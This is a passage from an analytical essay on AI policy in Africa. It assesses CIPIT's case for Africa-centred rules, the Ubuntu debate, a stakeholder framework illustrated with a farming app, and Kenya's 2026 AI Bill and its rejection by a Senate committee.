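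The OECD's 2026 case study is more recent and finds that clear mandates, coordination between ministries and monitoring were "still emerging in most countries". Governments often lack stable funding to maintain AI systems after the pilot stage, and declining foreign aid makes this harder. The twelve countries at its Nairobi workshop are a small sample. Governments that send officials to such an event are probably more active on AI than most, so the situation elsewhere may well be worse.

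Countries have made more progress on adopting national strategies, which is one of the tasks in the first phase of the African Union's strategy. According to the OECD's dates, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Libya and Nigeria adopted theirs in 2025. CIPIT reported the same year that 22 of the 35 countries interested in technical support from the African Union had received it.

Regional blocs have also begun to coordinate. The East African Community put a draft AI strategy to its ministers in November 2026, according to Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026). The OECD lists only two of the Community's eight members, Kenya and Rwanda, as having national strategies, so a regional strategy could give the other six a useful starting point. The ministers have also approved an introductory AI module for university students in all subjects, according to The Observer's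 *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026). This step is concrete but modest, because the ministers only told member states to consider adding the module to degree programmes.

The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc with 21 members, is also developing AI frameworks. It began consultations in July 2026, starting with Kenya and Zambia, and wants to harmonise its members' policies, standards and regulations (Whitehead, 2026, *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*). Kenya belongs to both blocs, so it may soon have to reconcile its national strategy with two regional texts as well as the continental one. A smaller group of neighbours may find it easier than all 55 African Union members to agree on practical matters such as data transfers. But unless the blocs and the African Union agree on how to divide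 responsibilities, they will add to the overlap that CIPIT complained about in 2024.

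## Why does CIPIT want Africa-centred rules, and does the argument hold?

CIPIT's researchers warn African governments drafting AI rules not to borrow from the European Union's AI Act of 2024 without substantial changes, even though borrowing could save time. The researchers make a good case for fitting rules to African conditions, but a much weaker one for basing those rules on a shared African ethic. Neither approach would solve the problem of regulators who can't enforce the laws they already have.

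### The argument in four steps

CIPIT's case is spread over several publications. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The effects of AI depend on local conditions.
2. The dominant ethical codes and rules for AI reflect the Global North, meaning Europe, North America and other rich regions.
3. Rules copied from there may therefore not suit African countries.
4. African countries have enough history and values in common to develop their own approach.

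Wairegi and colleagues point to local conditions such as a median age below 25, wide gaps in living standards between cities and the countryside, and the recent arrival of modern communications technology. AI could plausibly affect such societies differently. But their examples of biased AI, such as Amazon's recruiting software, come mostly from American companies and institutions. They show that AI can reproduce existing inequalities, but not that it does so differently in Africa.

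Karanja argues that AI ethics reflects the Global North because the dominant AI companies are based there and their design teams are mostly white or Asian. Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025), in *African Data Ethics*, similarly write that data technologies often reflect the values of the powerful countries that build them. But Africans have had some influence on international AI ethics. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, notes that six of the 24 experts who drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics came from Africa, and that 46 African states have endorsed it.

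Karanja also oversimplifies the Western philosophy she criticises by describing it as centred on utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much overall good they do. Utilitarianism is only one Western tradition, and Yilma describes Western ethics as based mainly on individual rights.

For the third step, Karanja says that policies copied from abroad may not be "fit for purpose" if governments ignore their own history, culture and politics. Kinfe Yilma, of the University of Leeds, and Grace Mutung'u, a research fellow at CIPIT, explain more clearly why copied rules might fail. In *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), they argue that European laws assume mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. Where regulators are weak and much data is exchanged informally, the same laws may protect few people.

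They add that Africa's first data protection and cybercrime laws drew directly on European ones, and they link this claim to the text of the Malabo Convention. The African standard that Karanja recommends may therefore be partly European in origin.

### Can Ubuntu guide AI policy?

The fourth step depends on what African countries have in common. Karanja refers to a "common history" and a "similar cultural value system", and proposes Ubuntu, the view that what happens to one person happens to the whole group, as a starting point for ethics. She expects rules based on Ubuntu to spread the benefits and risks of AI more widely and to do less harm to marginalised people. CIPIT also wants national strategies to reflect communal values, partly because it is concerned that algorithms designed for foreign audiences will shape African priorities.

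Neither text turns Ubuntu into a specific rule. A regulator guided by Ubuntu might, for example, require a village's consent as well as each farmer's before farm data is shared, because data from a few farms can reveal a lot about the soil and harvests of neighbours who never agreed to share anything. That would protect the neighbours, but it would also let village leaders block a service that an individual farmer wanted. Governments would need guidance on such conflicts before they could use Ubuntu in a law.

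Yilma asks whether Ubuntu contains specific principles, whether anyone could apply them to AI, and whether the whole continent shares them. His answers are mostly negative:

- **Principles:** In a 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed Ubuntu alongside a "communitarian ethos" and freedom from discrimination. The communitarian ethos largely repeats Ubuntu, and freedom from discrimination is a universal principle.
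- **Application:** The idea that people become persons through others doesn't tell a software developer how to design a product.
- **Reach:** Scholars often treat African ethics as sub-Saharan, which excludes about a dozen North African countries. Even in South Africa, the interim constitution mentioned Ubuntu but the current one doesn't.

Yilma also looked for Ubuntu in the AI plans of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's contains similar values, such as solidarity, and it doesn't name Ubuntu. His conclusion that Ubuntu is also missing from the continental initiatives is too strong, because he reports that the African Union wants AI guidelines to respect "values such as Ubuntu". But this brief mention fits his broader point that policymakers haven't worked out what Ubuntu requires.

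Yilma's findings on Egypt cast doubt on the high score Karanja gave it for data protection and African ethics. Egypt earned that score partly through its 2023 charter for responsible AI. Yilma finds that the charter's five principles, which include fairness and accountability, are common in Western guidelines. In the charter, Egypt describes itself as the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD's AI principles. Egypt wrote a national code, but the content isn't distinctively Egyptian or African.

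Ubuntu may also help marginalised people less than Karanja expects. According to the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), the researchers Mensah and van Wynsberghe warn that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu can reproduce marginalisation. They want to rework Ubuntu to account for unequal power between men and women. Karanja doesn't address this danger, although she writes that individuals must submit to their communities to qualify as persons.

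A defender of Ubuntu could reply that all ethical ideas begin vague. "Fairness" gives a developer little guidance until regulators and courts decide what it means in particular cases. Yilma would probably accept this, since he wants scholars and policymakers to define African AI ethics instead of abandoning it. But that work is still to be done, so CIPIT can't yet offer governments a usable framework based on Ubuntu.

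Karanja concedes that Africa isn't "homogeneous" and has no "unified philosophical approach". She replies that European countries also differ culturally and still produced a collective AI policy. The comparison shows that diverse countries can agree on rules, but it suggests that they don't need a shared philosophy to do so. Europe also had institutions that could bind its members, which the African Union lacks.

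### A framework for finding out who has a stake

Wairegi and colleagues offer something more practical than Ubuntu, a way to list everyone with a claim on an AI system. They define three basic stakes:

- **Fair economic opportunity:** being able to meet basic material needs and improve one's prospects.
- **Political equality:** being able to influence the rules and policies of public life.
- **Authenticity:** being able to develop and maintain a personal and communal identity.

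Each stake has two roles. Capitalists put money, labour or other resources into an AI project and expect a share of the gains, and beneficiaries are people or organisations whose finances are affected by its use. Regulators make or enforce the rules, and activists are people whose political and civil rights are at risk, or people who act for them. Authenticators hold a company to its stated values, and advocates expect its product to respect a community's norms.

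Every role also has three tiers. Primary stakeholders have a direct part in the project or feel its effects directly, secondary stakeholders are a step removed, and tertiary stakeholders have only a loose connection. The tiers measure distance from the project, not importance. For an imaginary app that advises farmers on crops, the roles might look like this:

| Role | Primary | Secondary | Tertiary |
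|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalists | Developers and investors | The company's personnel department | Casual users who add to its revenue |
| Beneficiaries | Farmers whose income changes | Shops that sell the recommended seed | Rival advice services |
| Regulators | Parliament and regulatory agencies | Inspectors | Lobbyists |
| Activists | Farmers whose rights are affected | Lawyers acting for them | Funds that pay the lawyers |
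| Authenticators | Staff who hold the company to its mission | Consumer protection agencies | Consumers who object to how it makes the app |
| Advocates | Farming communities that use the app | Communities to which the company made promises | The African Union |

Suppose the app recommends a fertiliser sold by one of its investors, and the fertiliser damages the soil. Farmers have claims in three roles, because they have lost income, may have had no say in the rules for such apps, and may have been given advice that didn't account for local farming practices. A government that consulted only the developers and investors would have heard from people in only one of the six roles.

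The framework doesn't show whose claim should take priority. Wairegi and colleagues admit that it doesn't deal with unequal power, conflicting interests or differences in influence, and leave these problems to be settled case by case. But a law on farming apps would have to settle them. The paper also applies its categories inconsistently. It lists regulatory agencies as secondary stakeholders in one place and primary regulators in another, so two researchers could map the same project differently.

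Little in the framework is specific to Africa, and its examples include Netflix users and inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration. The framework comes from stakeholder theory, a Western body of work on what companies owe to people other than their shareholders. But Wairegi and colleagues did choose versions of the theory that suited their purpose. One treats stakeholders as connected instead of separate, which the researchers think fits cultures that value collectiveness. Another, by the business ethicist Darryl Reed, gives companies more responsibilities in developing countries.

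CIPIT has since applied the framework to national AI strategies and data protection laws. Its *AI Stakeholder Framework Dashboard* shows how the three stakes apply to these documents and who is responsible to whom. This could help an official spot a group left out of a strategy. Like Karanja's scores, however, the dashboard covers only the promises made in the documents.

CIPIT reports that Kenya used the framework in its 2025 strategy, which would be a notable success for a small research centre. But CIPIT doesn't name any group that the drafters consulted, or any duty that they assigned, because of the framework.

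### How much borrowing does CIPIT accept?

CIPIT objects only to copying foreign ideas without adapting them, so it can consistently warn against Western models while using Western stakeholder theory and a scoring checklist based mainly on a World Economic Forum template. In its 2024 analysis of the continental strategy, CIPIT supported learning from the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, provided that African countries adapted what they took. Karanja's praise for Europe's collective policy also fits this position.

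This makes CIPIT's argument more reasonable but also less distinctive, since few people would recommend copying a foreign law unchanged. CIPIT has no general test for how much adaptation is enough, but its comments on Kenya's AI Bill give some idea of what it looks for.

### Kenya's AI Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in February 2026, would bring risk-based regulation to Kenya, in which the law bans the most dangerous uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. According to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026), the Bill borrows heavily from the EU's AI Act.

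According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), an independent AI Commissioner would sort systems into four categories:

- **Unacceptable risk:** systems that pose severe threats. Using one would be an offence, except where regulations allowed it.
- **High risk:** systems in critical sectors such as health care, education, agriculture, finance and employment. Providers and users would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment, and be able to explain how the systems reach decisions.
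- **Limited risk:** systems with moderate risks.
- **Minimal risk:** systems with negligible risks.

The crop-advice app would probably count as high risk because it is used in agriculture, even if it did little more than suggest planting dates. Anyone who deployed it without the required assessment could face a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both, which are heavy penalties for a small start-up.

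The Bill also has local features. The Commissioner would advise county governments on AI and include their high-risk systems in a public register. Providers whose AI affected employment would have to assess possible job losses and help retrain workers. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (2026), a University of Nairobi legal analysis, argues that these employment duties suit a labour market where AI is an immediate threat to routine work. It also criticises the Bill for adding new rules without properly explaining how they relate to existing laws.

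CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya’s evolving AI governance ecosystem* mainly criticises the Bill for lacking clear risk-classification criteria that take account of how Kenyans already use AI, a complaint similar to Karanja's about policy transplants. Ministers could add detailed criteria later through regulations, but until then a company wouldn't know how its AI would be classified. CIPIT also says the Bill came too early, because the government hadn't finished the national AI policy it began in November 2025. And it asks whether Kenya needs a new office when the Data Protection Commissioner might do the job.

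These criticisms are sensible, and none of them is an objection to risk-based regulation itself. CIPIT also credits the Bill with addressing human rights, an area in which Kenya scored only 6.03 out of 100 in a 2024 index of responsible AI. CIPIT is less fair in saying that the Bill's offences deal too narrowly with synthetic media, such as faked images and voices. The offences also cover discrimination, misuse of AI by public bodies and failure to assess job losses, as CIPIT's own summary partly shows.

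Onyango (2026), another Strathmore author, compared the Bill with nine global standards in *Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* and welcomed the strong alignment. For CIPIT, alignment isn't enough if the Bill doesn't also fit Kenya. Global alignment does matter, since Kenyan companies may want to sell abroad, but it can't show whether a Kenyan regulator could apply the law.

A Senate committee rejected the Bill in October 2026 over fears that harsh penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. In December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill.

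The committee agreed with CIPIT that the policy should come first, though this doesn't show that CIPIT persuaded it. The Bill's problems also don't prove that European-style rules fail in Africa, because the Bill never took effect and a law written entirely in Kenya could also have had excessive penalties.

### Would home-grown rules be easier to enforce?

Yilma and Mutung'u report that many African countries have data protection laws but no supervisory body, or one without the resources to do its job. They fear that new AI laws would have the same problem. This is their most serious concern, but it applies to any law, whether African or European in origin, because a regulator with no inspectors can't enforce either.

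They suggest that copying may be part of the cause, because lawmakers rarely considered local conditions when they adopted European rules. This is possible, but they say only "perhaps" and don't compare copied laws with home-grown ones. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether data protection laws fail because they are foreign or because governments don't pay for enforcement.

Home-grown rules would have an advantage if they were designed for weak regulators. A country could begin with a few clear duties for the riskiest public systems and give the work to existing bodies. Kenya's data protection regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, has already published a *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Given its record on the Data Protection Act, though, it would need more money and staff to take on AI as well.

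Until better rules are ready, Yilma and Mutung'u want governments to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive areas such as health care. Governments could probably enforce this in public hospitals, whose purchasing they control, but private clinics would be harder to police. Someone would still have to decide which systems were high risk, the same problem CIPIT found in Kenya's Bill. A broad moratorium could also stop useful work, such as the AI screening for tuberculosis and cervical cancer in Ethiopia and Rwanda that Yilma and Mutung'u mention.

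Their questions for lawmakers are more useful than the moratorium. They ask how companies and governments use AI in Africa, who controls the data, and who suffers when systems make mistakes. They make this case for local rules without mentioning Ubuntu. A government could answer these questions by studying hospitals, welfare offices and farming apps in its own country, whether or not Africans share a single ethical tradition.
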